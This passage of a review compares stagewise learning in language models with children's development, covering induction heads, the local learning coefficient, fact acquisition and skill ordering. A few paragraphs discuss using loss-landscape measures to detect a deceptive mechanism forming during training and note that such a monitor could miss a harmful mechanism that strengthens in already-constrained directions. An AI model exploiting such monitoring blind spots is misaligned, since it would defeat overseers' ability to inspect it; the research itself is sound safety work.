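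The other evidence also fits poorly with the idea that only simple abilities emerge suddenly. Induction appears abruptly even though it requires two heads in different layers to work together, and the attention structure that emerges suddenly in BERT concerns relations between words. A better explanation may be that an ability changes abruptly when it needs several parts that are of little use separately. For example, a previous-token head contributes nothing to induction until another head can use its output.

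### Stages in models and in children

Induction heads meet the criterion of internal reorganisation better than any stage Piaget described, because researchers can measure the heads separately from the behaviour and can remove them. They also meet the criterion of abruptness on measures without a pass/fail threshold. They appear at a consistent point in the order of learning across models, although part of that order is inevitable because an induction head needs information about previous words to work. The best evidence that a later ability depends on an earlier one comes from the BERT experiments, where suppressing the attention structure also held back the model's learning of grammar.

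None of these studies tested children, so a childhood counterpart to the start of in-context learning is at most a suggestion. Children do use what they have just heard. For example, a two-year-old may keep the article when repeating a parent's phrase. But this does not show that the ability appears suddenly or that anything like an induction head produces it.

The comparison is also hard to test, because a model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, whereas a child's brain changes during a conversation. An experimenter can therefore separate in-context learning from ordinary learning in a model but not easily in a child. A study could play children short sequences of made-up words and measure whether they anticipate the second word of a repeated pair. If the same children went from chance to reliable anticipation within a few weeks, and better memory did not explain the change, it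 could be compared with the transition in models. The models would still have had far more experience with language, since those trained by Olsson and colleagues reached the transition after at least 2.5 billion tokens, roughly 25 times as much language as a child hears by the age of 12.

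## Finding stages in the shape of the loss

Olsson and colleagues could date the formation of induction heads because they already knew what these heads do. Researchers in developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training, try to detect such changes without knowing in advance what will change. They often look for them in the geometry of the loss, meaning how the loss responds to small changes in the weights.

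Part of the motive is safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that if a capability can appear after a little more training, tests of an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the finished model. A developer might also have no test that could detect a worrying structure, such as a mechanism for deceiving users, as it formed. A general signal that the model had reorganised internally would at least show which checkpoints to inspect.

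### Valleys and catastrophes

The idea of development in this research comes mainly from biology, not child psychology. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues report the field's best-known experiment in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), which first appeared in 2024. They draw inspiration partly from the British biologist Conrad Waddington and the French mathematician René Thom.

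In 1957 Waddington pictured an embryonic cell as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys. At each fork the cell's range of possible fates narrows, until it becomes, say, a muscle cell or a nerve cell. Thom studied how such a landscape can change smoothly until a valley disappears and the ball has to roll into another one. His work founded catastrophe theory, which van der Maas and Molenaar later applied to children's understanding of conservation. The research by Hoogland and colleagues therefore shares some mathematics with this work on children, but it uses no data from children.

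In a neural network, the landscape is the loss, and each position in it is a setting of all the weights. Training moves the network downhill. Hoogland and colleagues measure how much freedom the weights have around the network's current position and how this freedom changes during training.

### Measuring freedom by volume

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and only their sum affects its predictions. Raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 then leaves the predictions unchanged. This freedom is called degeneracy, and large networks have a great deal of it. Classical statistics mostly assumes that the data determine one best setting of the weights. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, covers models for which this assumption fails.

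The theory's main measure of degeneracy is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's own. The volume V of this region shrinks as ε does, and the LLC is the exponent that describes how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant, and the formula leaves out a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases. The table shows the LLC for four simple losses.

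| Loss above the minimum | Role of the weights | LLC | Share of the volume left when ε falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | Both matter | 1 | 1/100 |
| (u + v)² | Only the sum matters | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | Both matter, but small changes hardly raise the loss | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| u⁴ | v is unused, and small changes to u hardly raise the loss | 1/4 | About 1/3 |

If all d weights of a network matter in the ordinary way, as in the first row, its LLC is d/2. Each unused weight lowers the LLC by 1/2, so a higher LLC means less degeneracy and, in that sense, a more complex solution. Researchers often describe a low LLC as flatness, but this is slightly misleading because steepness doesn't affect the LLC, which is the same for the losses u² and 5u².

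Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, an algorithm takes many small random steps through the weights. It also steers towards lower loss and back towards the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(L̄ − L₀)

where L₀ is the loss at the checkpoint, L̄ is the average loss along the walk, and nβ sets how strongly the algorithm favours low loss. If the weights have a lot of freedom, the walk can wander without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 walks of 200 steps for each checkpoint of their language model, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor.

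### Why a better solution might have to wait

Singular learning theory also offers a reason for learning to happen in stages. It considers an ideal Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over every possible setting of the weights and updates that belief as data arrive. Most of the belief ends up in the region with the lowest free energy, F. Its main terms are

F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of samples, L is the loss of the best solution in the region, and the logarithm is natural. The first term penalises errors and grows in proportion to the data. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly. A simple, rather inaccurate solution can therefore win at first and lose later.

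Suppose a second solution has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 10 higher. It takes over when 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, which happens at about 9,100 samples.

| Samples | Gain from lower loss (0.01n) | Cost of higher LLC (10 log n) | Belief in the second solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 69.1 | Almost 0% |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 85.2 | Almost 0% |
| 8,600 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 1% |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 50% |
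| 9,640 | 96.4 | 91.7 | 99% |
| 20,000 | 200.0 | 99.0 | Almost 100% |

Nearly all the change happens within about 1,000 samples, although those samples are no different from the earlier ones. Midway through, belief has two peaks. This resembles bimodality, which van der Maas and Molenaar list as a sign of a true transition.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues tested whether changes in the LLC correspond to meaningful periods of training. Their language model was a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters. They estimated its LLC throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off. They looked for what the model had learned in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

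| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three and four tokens; use of word position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads, the first half of the induction mechanism |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, with a rise in in-context learning |
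| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing that the researchers could identify |

Near the end of the first stage, the model's loss came within 0.3 nats of the lowest possible for a model that uses only the current token. Until then, removing its information about word position had made almost no difference to the loss. The first two stages go from short sequences to longer ones, the same order Michaelov and colleagues found in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

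The model's vocabulary had only 5,000 tokens, so it split many ordinary words into pieces. Much of what the model learned in the first stage was how to finish words, such as adding "le" to "strugg".

The most suggestive result for safety came from the second stage. The heads that would later carry out induction began to read from and write to the same part of the model's internal representation before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any induction. However, Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished model.

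To find the stage boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve, measured its slope on a logarithmic time scale, and counted a point as part of a plateau if the slope fell below a threshold. They acknowledge that different smoothing, thresholds, time scales or checkpoint spacing could produce different boundaries, but say that once these settings are fixed, the procedure finds the stages automatically.

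The match between stages and abilities is looser than it appears in the table. Attention to the previous token was already rising in some heads during the second stage and was still rising in the fourth. A researcher who tracks enough measures will probably find one that changes in almost any stretch of training. A stricter test would check whether the LLC boundaries match changes in ability better than randomly placed boundaries do. Hoogland and colleagues report finding nothing in the fifth stage, which counts in the study's favour because a very flexible search would probably have found something.

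The stages also need not be abrupt. Plateaus separate periods of change, and the second stage lasted 5,600 steps. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be even more gradual. Their results are therefore better evidence about whether a network's internal organisation changes than about whether it changes suddenly.

### A model that simplified itself

The second model had about 50,000 parameters and did not process language. Each input was a series of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the missing number in the last pair. The rule differed between series, so the model had to work it out from the earlier pairs.

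In the first stage, up to step 1,000, the model learned to answer roughly zero every time, which is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples. In the second stage, up to step 40,000, it learned to use the examples, and its loss fell by 2.21 while its LLC rose by 149.

In the next two stages, the LLC fell by 12.3 and then by 44.1, while the loss improved by only 0.07 and 0.05. Many of the weights in the model's final normalisation layer, which rescales its internal values, shrank to zero. The output then depended on fewer of the other weights, which Hoogland and colleagues think explains part of the fall in the LLC. Over the same period, the model kept improving on typical series but got worse at those with unusually large numbers, a decline that the loss alone would not have shown.

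Two simpler, standard measures of the loss landscape's curvature revealed only one of this model's four stage boundaries. The fifth stage had no clear interpretation, as in the language model.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five seeds. The regression model went through the same five stages every time. The language model always went through its first four stages, but its last stage split further in three of the five runs. The stages are reliable for these two set-ups, but the researchers describe the models as case studies and do not claim that other architectures or training texts would produce the same stages.

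### From Bayesian learners to gradient descent

The free energy formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner that compares all regions of the loss landscape at once as its data grow. Real training uses gradient descent, which adjusts one set of weights step by step and may never come near a better solution.

The formula does not predict when the stages occur in these experiments. In the language model's fourth stage, the loss fell by 0.40 and the LLC rose by 8.62. If the start and end of that stage were two competing solutions, the formula would predict a switch between them at about 100 samples, but the stage began only after 8,500 training steps. Although this comparison is rough, partly because the size of an LLC estimate depends on the sampler's settings, it shows that the formula is an analogy here rather than a working model of training.

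The stages with a falling LLC are a more basic problem. By the formula's main terms, a solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC has a lower free energy at any sample size, so an ideal Bayesian learner would have preferred it from the start. Those terms therefore cannot explain why the network reached it late. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that fully explaining these stages is an open problem, and that the formula's smaller terms may also matter.

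Another difficulty is that the LLC is defined in theory only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues say the estimates remain stable if the sampler stays close to its starting point, though they don't know why the method works away from a minimum.

Defenders of the approach acknowledge that Bayesian inference and gradient descent differ. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues of small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Both Bayesian inference and gradient descent moved rapidly between different ways of encoding the data, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the same time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, explicitly treat training as if it were Bayesian learning, derive predictions, and test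 them on networks trained in the ordinary way.

This defence is reasonable, but it means the theory has to be judged by its predictions. Hoogland and colleagues also became more careful about claiming causation. An earlier version of their title had degeneracy "drive" stagewise development, while the final one joins the two with "and". They call their evidence "suggestive" and leave it to later work to show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure.

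### When an example helps and when it hurts

Lee and colleagues derived predictions about the influence of individual training examples. One example influences another if giving it more weight in training changes the model's loss on the other. Standard methods assign each pair of examples a single influence, regardless of when in training the model saw them. Lee and colleagues instead estimated influence at each checkpoint, using the same kind of random walk as for the LLC. If model weights that give low loss on one example also tend to give low loss on the other, training on the first should reduce the loss on the second.

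Suppose that the learner is moving from an old solution to a new one, and let π be its belief in the new one. The relation between the losses on examples i and j then gains an extra term:

π(1 − π) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ

where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in loss between the two solutions on each example. If the new solution lowers one loss by 0.5 and the other by 0.4, the term is 0.002 when π is 1% and 0.05 when π is 50%. It is therefore largest in the middle of the transition. If the new solution lowers one loss but raises the other, the term is negative, so training on one example may temporarily hurt the other. Influence can also change sign because the two solutions treat the examples differently.

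Lee and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early in training, the "dog" example helped the network learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later the example made it harder to learn about sparrows, because the network was now learning how mammals differ from birds. When the researchers retrained the network without the dog example, the effect on its loss for other examples followed a similar pattern.

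Lee and colleagues also removed examples for short periods of training, and found that removing an example had the largest effect when its estimated influence was at its peak. This is better causal evidence than two curves changing at the same time. However, the network was so simple that researchers could already derive its stages mathematically. In language models, Lee and colleagues report sudden changes in the influence of tokens such as delimiters and repeated patterns, which coincide with transitions that were already known.

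These peaks resemble one of van der Maas and Molenaar's signs, large swings after a small disturbance, which was untested in children's conservation. Lee and colleagues cite Piaget among others on how concepts reorganise, but all their data come from networks. The LLC has no practical counterpart in children, because estimating it requires thousands of small changes to a learner's weights. Sensitivity to a small disturbance is easier to compare, because researchers could give children brief practice on conservation at different times and see whether it has the most effect just before they switch strategies.

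### Larger models

An LLC calculated for the whole model can show that something has changed but not where. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 refinement by George Wang and colleagues, who calculated the LLC for each attention head separately, again in a two-layer model. Heads with the same function had similar curves, although the calculation used no information about function. Heads with a high LLC tended to memorise common token sequences, including ones interrupted by other tokens, while those with a low LLC tended to follow simple rules such as induction. Wang and colleagues also used the method to find a previously undescribed group of heads that handle these token sequences.

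By 2026, researchers had applied the LLC or related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the outputs of other models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, argue that this work had no independently identified mechanism to check the measurements against. They supplied one for Pythia-1B, which is more than 300 times the size of Hoogland and colleagues' language model.

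The mechanism was for choosing the correct closing bracket, such as ")" after "( [ ]". Ji and colleagues disabled or altered parts of the finished model and found that the task depended on 26 of its 144 attention heads and other components. They then measured the geometry of the loss around all 144 at every checkpoint and compared it with how much the model's predictions changed when they disabled each component.

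The standard sampler failed at this scale. It moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the original model. Keeping the sampler close enough to preserve the predictions produced an estimate that reflected only that restriction. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the method works unchanged on models much larger than those Hoogland and colleagues studied, although this failure does not prove that the estimates for those smaller models were wrong.

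Ji and colleagues therefore used only changes small enough to leave the predictions almost intact. Changes in the total curvature of the loss around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when they replaced the component's own importance with the typical trend across the whole model, so most of the agreement came from changes that all the components shared.

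A second measure, closer to the LLC, roughly counted the directions in which the weights had little freedom. It was more specific to each component, but it largely missed the growth of the bracket mechanism. For the 26 components in that mechanism, changes in the count correlated with changes in importance at only 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the other components. Ji and colleagues explain that these 26 components grew stronger in directions that were already constrained. Since the LLC ignores steepness, it could miss this kind of growth too. This would be a serious gap in a safety monitor, because a harmful mechanism could grow stronger in the same way.

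The study does not directly contradict Hoogland and colleagues. It did not test for plateaus, and Pythia-1B learned the task gradually and incompletely, reaching a final accuracy of 59.5%. The study also covers only one model and one artificial task. At the end of training, ranking the components by an LLC estimate gave roughly the same order as ranking them by importance, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

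The LLC remains unproven as a warning system. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have matched its changes to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages in the LLC of a whole model. A small but dangerous mechanism might therefore go undetected. Measuring single components, or using only text related to a particular danger, might make the method more sensitive, but choosing that text requires some idea of what to look for.

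## How facts are acquired

Almost every sentence contains evidence about grammar, whereas a particular fact, such as where a politician was born, may appear in only a few documents. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence that models learn grammar and facts at different speeds. The team retrained RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters that fills in missing words, and tested about 62 checkpoints from a run of a million steps. The model reached 97% of its best average scores on two sets of grammar tests after 20% and 36% of training, but needed more than half of training to do so on most tests of facts and common sense.

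The order of learning was the same whether the model trained on Wikipedia, news or stories, but the choice of text affected the learning of facts most. A model trained on stories learned facts very slowly. Results also varied between fact tests. Scores on one set, T-REx, levelled off early, scores on another kept rising, and the model barely learned a third. An earlier study of a similar model used only part of T-REx and concluded that factual knowledge did not generally improve during training.

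Like the 90% rule in Evanson and colleagues' study, the 97% rule makes skills that improve slowly look as if they were learned late, even if they began improving immediately. "Fast" is also relative, since 20% of this run was about 25 billion tokens, roughly 250 times the language a child hears by age 12.

The tests differed in difficulty as well. A minimal pair requires a choice between two sentences, but in the fact tests the model had to rank the right word above every other word in the vocabulary. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the common-sense tests also compared two sentences, such as "Money can be used for buying cars" and the same sentence with "stars", and the model was slow to learn most of those too.

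### A plateau before the first facts

It is hard to know how often a fact appears in natural training text. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. Each person's biographies gave all six in random order and varied wording. The researchers kept some of each person's wordings out of training and used them for testing, so a model could not pass by repeating a sentence from its training text. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on 16,000 batches of 128 biographies, or about 32 biographies per person.

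Learning went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned which answers were possible. It predicted one of the 500 companies as an employer, for example, but could not tell who worked where. An employer's name then has a surprisal of about 9 bits, the same as a random draw from 500 names.
2. Its loss on the attributes stopped falling, and its accuracy stayed near zero.
3. It began to connect names with attributes, and accuracy climbed.

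The length of the middle plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people described. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this is because a model must read several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that name. The same phases appeared in models of up to about 400 million parameters and in one recurrent model.

The model's attention changed during the plateau, even though its accuracy did not improve. Earlier research suggests that transformers recall a fact about a person in three steps. Attention in the first layer combines the parts of the name. Feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, then use the combined name to look up stored facts. Finally, attention in a late layer copies the requested fact to the position where the model outputs it. Zucchet and colleagues found that the first step emerged within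 a few hundred training steps, while the attention to names needed for the last step grew throughout the plateau. They argue that until this attention develops, the correction from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name.

To test this, they restarted training but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those of a model they had already trained. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau. When they came from steps 500 and 1,000, it learned more slowly than with untrained patterns, probably because attention at that point went to the words that indicate the type of attribute instead of to the name.

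This experiment is better evidence than any of the grammar curves that one kind of learning has to wait for another. However, it used a single artificial task, and the researchers replaced all the attention patterns at once, so it does not isolate the final copying step. In ordinary pretraining, a model could build its recall circuit on very common facts and then use it for rarer ones, so it might learn later facts without a separate plateau.

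### Uneven exposure and confident errors

Zucchet and colleagues also varied how often each person appeared. They made the frequency of the person ranked i proportional to

1/i^α

so that α = 0 gives everyone the same number of biographies and a higher α favours the most common people. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the most common of 64,000 people appears about 2,300 times as often as the least common. Repetition of a few names seems to help the model build the recall circuit, but it then learns the rare people more slowly.

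The best results came from training a model on a small group of people first and then on everyone. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way reached 95% accuracy. A model trained on only 83,000 of them learned those almost perfectly, which amounts to 63% of the whole population. Zucchet and colleagues liken this schedule to infancy, when a baby repeatedly sees a few familiar faces, but they did not test the analogy on data from children.

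The model began making confident errors at almost the same time as it began acquiring knowledge. The researchers tested it on 16,000 people who had never appeared in training. The best possible response would have been to spread its probability over all the answers. Soon after the plateau ended, the model instead began to favour particular wrong answers, although it was less confident about these people than about those in its training data.

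Training the finished model on new people made its performance on the original people collapse within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Extra training on people already in the training data caused no such collapse, and it raised accuracy on those who had rarely appeared there from about 50% to nearly 70%.

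### Familiar names before correct answers

A model can also answer a factual question correctly without knowing the fact. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to predict the model's choices from how often each name had appeared in training so far, the order of the names in the question, and the countries' true areas.

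They trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text, to which they added different amounts of correct comparisons.

| Share of added comparisons | What the model's choices followed |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | The more frequent name, then position in the question; never the true areas |
| 0.1% | The more frequent name, then position, then the true areas from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | The more frequent name, then the true areas within the first 1,000 steps |

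The preference for frequent names peaked around step 200 in every case, which fits the early phase when models predict words mainly by frequency.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models trained without added comparisons. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion-parameter model began to after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. Chan and colleagues tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, each in two directions, such as "larger" and "smaller". After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of the 18 cases.

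Large countries tend to be mentioned more often, so a model that chooses the more familiar name will often answer "Which is larger?" correctly and "Which is smaller?" incorrectly. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model had learned the fact much earlier than it did. Adults also tend to guess that a city they recognize is larger than one they don't, so the shortcut is not particularly childlike.

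When Chan and colleagues made all the names about equally common, the frequency phase weakened and correct comparisons came sooner. The biography study found that uneven data shortened the plateau, although Chan and colleagues describe it as having found the same benefit from balanced data. The two results are compatible because uneven exposure can help a model build a way to recall facts while also making frequency a more useful shortcut. Even in the biography study, equal exposure was better once the plateau was over.

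### How many exposures a fact needs

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model learns from training on a passage once. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models and inserted 120 passages about invented entities, some once and others ten times at intervals of 100 steps. Each time a model trained on a passage, the probability it assigned to the facts in that passage jumped and then declined. The fraction of the gain that remained fell linearly with the logarithm of time, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The gain faded somewhat more slowly when the repetitions were paraphrases instead of exact copies.

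If a model loses everything it gained from reading a fact before it reads that fact again, the gains cannot accumulate. Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold", a maximum gap between readings beyond which a model never learns a fact, however long it trains. This would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. But the researchers extrapolated the threshold from the fitted lines, and they measured probabilities without checking whether the model could produce the facts in an answer.

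A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each reading than one with 1 billion. But a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per reading than one trained on 170 billion. Children, by contrast, learn words faster as they get older. In the biography study, though, the model did learn new groups of people more easily as training went on, probably because its attention was still improving. A model trained on 170 billion tokens is presumably past that phase.

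Estimates of how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact vary widely. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) mixed invented biographies into web text, while *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counted real facts in Wikipedia.

| Study | What counts as one exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues, 128,000 people, small group first | A biography | 95% accuracy after an average of 16 |
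| Lu and Zhang | A biography | Accuracy rises from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 |
| Christoph and colleagues | A sentence that mentions both the subject and the answer | 26–33% accuracy below 1,024; 79–89% from 1,024 upwards |

Part of the gap comes from how mentions are counted. A sentence can mention both the Boeing 747 and Boeing without stating who made the aircraft, and *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) raises this problem for counts from natural text in general. In its experiment with invented facts, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 to 100 exposures would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The lower group in the Wikipedia study also combines facts that appeared hundreds of times with facts that never appeared.

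A model's loss is a poor indicator of how it acquires facts. When Lu and Zhang trained a model with less precise arithmetic, its loss on web text was only about 2% higher, but it needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to learn the same facts.

Repetition does not guarantee that a model will learn a fact or keep it. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) adjusted the frequency of invented facts every 1,000 steps to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter model's learning on a planned course. The model still answered only 25% of the questions correctly at the end. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact usually helps a model learn it but sometimes fails, and that removing them does not always prevent learning.

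*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) followed real facts through the training of a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia. The model learned some facts that had appeared in ten or fewer passages and forgot some that had appeared in over a thousand. It learned the most in the final stretch of training, which does not fit a simple pattern of early learning followed by steady forgetting.

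A model can give a wrong answer about a fact it still partly retains. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact after another by repeating statements. Facts that it could no longer give as answers had kept about 69% of their original gain in log probability. In most of its wrong answers, the model gave the newest fact instead.

### What children keep from a few exposures

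Children can remember something about a new word after very few exposures, which psychologists call fast mapping. In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett described a study in which an adult asked three- and four-year-olds to fetch an olive green tray, calling it the "chromium" tray, not the red one. Weeks later, many still remembered something about the word, but often only that it named a colour.

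Lori Markson and Paul Bloom (1997) taught children of the same age that one unfamiliar object was called a "koba" and that another had come from the experimenter's uncle. A month later, the children still picked out the right objects more often than chance, and they remembered the fact about as well as the word. Younger children may remember less. Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson (2008) found that two-year-olds could work out which object a new name referred to, but mostly could not find it again five minutes later unless an adult had drawn attention to the object while naming it.

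These studies measured whether children could choose an object from a small set. Their results are comparable with the counts for models only if this is as hard as producing one city out of 800, and it is probably much easier. The exposures also differ, because the child has the object in view, while the model gets only a sentence among many others in a batch. A three-year-old already has years of experience, so the fair comparison is with a model late in training.

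Tests given immediately may measure something like in-context learning, so only delayed tests of children are comparable with what a model learns during training. Children's month-long memory for the uncle's gift suggests that they need fewer exposures than the small models in these studies, but nobody has measured how many fewer on the same task. A researcher could do so by training a model on one description of an invented object, continuing with other text, and then asking it to choose among ten objects.

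### Whether grammar comes before facts

Children learn a lot about the world before they learn much grammar. In experiments by Renée Baillargeon and colleagues in the 1980s, five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through a solid box. Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley (2012) found that babies of six to nine months look towards foods and parts of the body when a parent names them. Both abilities appear well before children combine words. These looking tests show that babies have expectations about objects and know some word meanings, but they don't show that babies can recall a statement.

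Most factual tests for models concern named people, places and organisations. Children usually speak in full sentences for years before they learn facts of this kind, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Models and children both acquire basic grammar before such facts, but this is weak evidence that they develop in the same way, because both encounter common sentence patterns far more often than any one of these facts.

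Everyday knowledge is better evidence for a reversal. Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa on questions such as what you can use to bathe a dog, and the model improved on them slowly. Toddlers learn what happens at bath time by taking baths, but the model learns from text, and writers seldom state what every reader already knows. The reversal is therefore probably due more to what each learner is exposed to than to a different programme of development.

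Whether models appear to learn grammar before facts thus depends mostly on which facts and thresholds researchers choose. Even within RoBERTa the two overlapped, since scores on one set of facts levelled off early while some points of grammar took much longer. A fairer test would compare facts and grammatical patterns that occur equally often in the training text, test both with pairs of sentences, and follow the whole learning curve.

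## The order of arithmetic and reasoning skills

Reasoning tasks often have to be learned in a certain order because the harder ones contain the easier ones. For example, working out (3 + 4) × 2 requires addition. Facts have no necessary order, since a model can learn one politician's birthplace without learning any other's.

### Ninety-one small tasks

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* proposes the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that different models learn skills in the same stable order during pretraining, and that a skill combining several others appears after them. The curriculum is implicit because nobody arranges the training text by difficulty.

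To test this, the researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. Turning "run" into "running" and capitalizing a letter are simple tasks, and turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines them. The model is given a few solved examples and must then produce exactly the right answer. A skill counts as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds 80%. The skills were learned in roughly the following order.

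| Place in the order | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Copying; working out a simple pronoun | "gTpigTHK" → "gTpigTHK" |
| Early | Changing between capitals and small letters | "b" → "B" |
| Middle | Changing the form of a word | "child" → "children" |
| Later | Translation and other tasks that need knowledge | "hello" → "bonjour" |
| Last or never | Multistep arithmetic, harder reasoning, many composites | Start with 10, subtract 3, multiply by 4 → 28 |

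The researchers ranked the tasks by when each model learned them and compared the rankings. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was lowest, at 0.64, between a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and an OLMo-2 model with 13 billion. The rankings for two LLM360 models, one oriented towards ordinary text and the other towards computer code, still correlated at 0.87.

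Children learn these skills in a different order. English-speaking children begin to use "-ing" and plural "-s" at about two, years before they learn capital letters, whereas the models could change the case of a letter before they could form plurals. The tests also differ, because a toddler says "running" to describe what someone is doing, while the model has to infer from the examples that the task is to add "-ing".

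Some tests are very short, so a task's exact place in the order is uncertain. The basic arithmetic test has only 10 questions. A model with a 70% chance of answering each one correctly would get at least nine right about 15% of the time, and one lucky score is enough for the skill to count as learned. But the agreement between models hardly fell when the researchers required a score above 80% at three checkpoints in a row.

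### Whether the parts come first

The evidence for the second half of the hypothesis is weaker. In 54 of 76 comparisons (71%), a composite task came no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it came before one of them, and in 3 it came before both. If the three tasks came in random order, the composite would be last a third of the time, so there is a clear tendency, but the hypothesis as formally stated allows no exceptions.

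Part of the tendency follows from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently. It passes both component tests but fails the composite test, because it gets both steps right only 72% of the time. To pass the composite test, it would need to get each step right about 89% of the time. The model would therefore tend to pass the composite test later even if it could already chain the two steps, which makes this another of Brainerd's measurement sequences.

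Composites that a model never learns probably also inflate the count, because the study places all unlearned tasks together at the end of the order. Twelve of the 38 composites require spelling a word backwards, such as translating "hola" to "hello" and then reversing it to "olleh", and the models' accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero.

The exceptions may also come from the tests. All three cases in which a composite task came before both of its components involve giving a first letter. The example of the simple first-letter task uses a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use a single word, so the simple task may have been the harder test.

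The researchers then looked for the order in the models' internal representations. For each task, they averaged a model's representations of the prompts it answered correctly. They then predicted the learning curves of 26 composite tasks from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The average error rose from about 11 percentage points to 24 when they used only simple tasks to make the predictions. A composite task's learning curve therefore depends on something besides the simple skills it combines, perhaps the ability to chain steps. The method cannot predict a skill before it appears, because it uses the other tasks' scores at the same checkpoint.

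### How the definition of "learned" changes the order

The agreement between models depends heavily on using a fixed threshold. A relative threshold is instead a share of the model's own best score, as in Evanson and colleagues' 90% rule. The invented scores below show how the choice of threshold can reverse the order of skills.

| Billions of tokens | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 200 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
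| Translation, both models | 30% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% | 98% |
| Arithmetic, small model | 10% | 44% | 49% | 52% | 53% | 54% |
| Arithmetic, large model | 10% | 44% | 49% | 52% | 60% | 90% |

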